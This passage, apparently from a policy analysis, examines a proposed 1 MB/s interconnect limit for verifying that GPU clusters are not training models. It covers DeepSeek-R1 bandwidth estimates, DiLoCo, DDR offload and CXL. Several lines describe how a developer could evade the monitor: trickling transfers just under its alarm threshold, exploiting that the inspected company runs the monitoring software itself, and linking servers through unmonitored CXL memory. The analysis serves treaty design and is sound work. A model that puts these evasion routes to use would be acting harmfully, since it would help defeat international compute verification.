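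Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the bandwidth a group of GPUs needs for training and for inference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its 16-bit gradients take up 1.34 TB, so a group that sends and receives all of them every 10 seconds during training needs about 270 GB/s. For inference, 72 GPUs might each process 10,000 tokens per second. At 2 bytes per token, that is only 1.4 MB/s in total.

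They tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each:

| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | up to 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | about 0.01 MB/s on average |

Based on these results, the paper proposes a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. Its own DeepSeek-R1 example would slightly exceed this limit, and loading a model onto the servers also exceeds it, so a real agreement would need a higher limit or some exceptions.

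The infrequent exchanges came from DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally combines its changes with the others'. In the test, the servers did this every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring software still detected the bursts, but a developer could spread the transfers out. The system also raises an alarm at 2 GB per hour, so sending 100 GB just below that rate would take about 50 hours, which is slow but possible.

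Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype is easy to fool, because the company under inspection runs the monitoring software on its own hardware. They also leave open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model, or methods that train only a small share of the weights.

### How offload affects interconnect limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't discuss offload or CXL. Offload could weaken an interconnect limit by letting fewer connected GPUs train a larger model, because data moving between a GPU and its own server's DDR doesn't cross the network.

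This makes little difference for pre-training on HBM accelerators. If each GPU in an isolated server with eight H200s sustains 400 TFLOPS, the server can do about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations in nine months. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 billion parameters, whose states already fit in the server's HBM. Adding DDR would make room for a larger model, but the server couldn't train it on enough text in that time.

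The same server can hold the states of a 70-billion-parameter model in HBM, or of a 125-billion-parameter model in 2 TB of DDR. An interconnect limit wouldn't prevent fine-tuning in either case, however, because all the communication stays inside the server.

Offload helps most when a developer combines it with a method like DiLoCo. Each group of connected GPUs then needs a complete copy of the model states, since it can't share them with other groups over the slow network. For the 91-billion-parameter model in the $10^{24}$ run, holding one copy in GDDR would take 61 RTX 4090s, while a single eight-card server could hold it in DDR. DiLoCo also needs another copy of the weights and another running average, which bring the total to about 2.2 TB, but many servers have room for that.

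Even so, a 1 MB/s limit would be a severe obstacle. To combine the changes from all 46 servers, each server would have to send and receive about 360 GB at 16 bits per parameter. This takes

$$\frac{364 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes}}{10^{6} \text{ bytes per second}} \approx 4.2 \text{ days}$$

At 52 seconds per step, the servers would complete about 7,000 steps between exchanges, fourteen times as many as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, and could combine their work only about 65 times in nine months. Their copies would diverge between exchanges, probably making training much less efficient. Compressing the changes to 4 bits per parameter would reduce the interval to about 1,750 steps. Progress in compression and low-communication training could therefore loosen this limit more than additional DDR could, although DDR lets developers with small servers use those methods.

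The size of the group inside the limit also matters. Companies often run a large model on dozens of connected GPUs, so an agreement may have to allow groups of 72 or more. At the 1,233 TFLOPS that NVIDIA measured on the GB300, 72 of these GPUs could complete a $10^{24}$ run in about 130 days without any outside connection, and they would have enough HBM to do it without DDR. An agreement with a strict training limit would therefore need smaller groups or direct monitoring of what each group does.

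CXL creates a separate gap, because servers that share a memory pool can exchange data without using their normal network. In the CXL-CCL tests, each GPU could read from or write to the pool at about 20 GB/s, which is 20,000 times the proposed limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype monitors the main Ethernet connection and PCIe traffic inside each server. An inspector would also have to check for CXL cables and any other links between servers.

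An agreement could also restrict CXL switches. This would be far easier than restricting DDR, because few companies make the switches and most servers don't need one. But it would do little to prevent offload, which doesn't need a switch. Restricting the switches therefore makes sense mainly as part of a limit on fast links.
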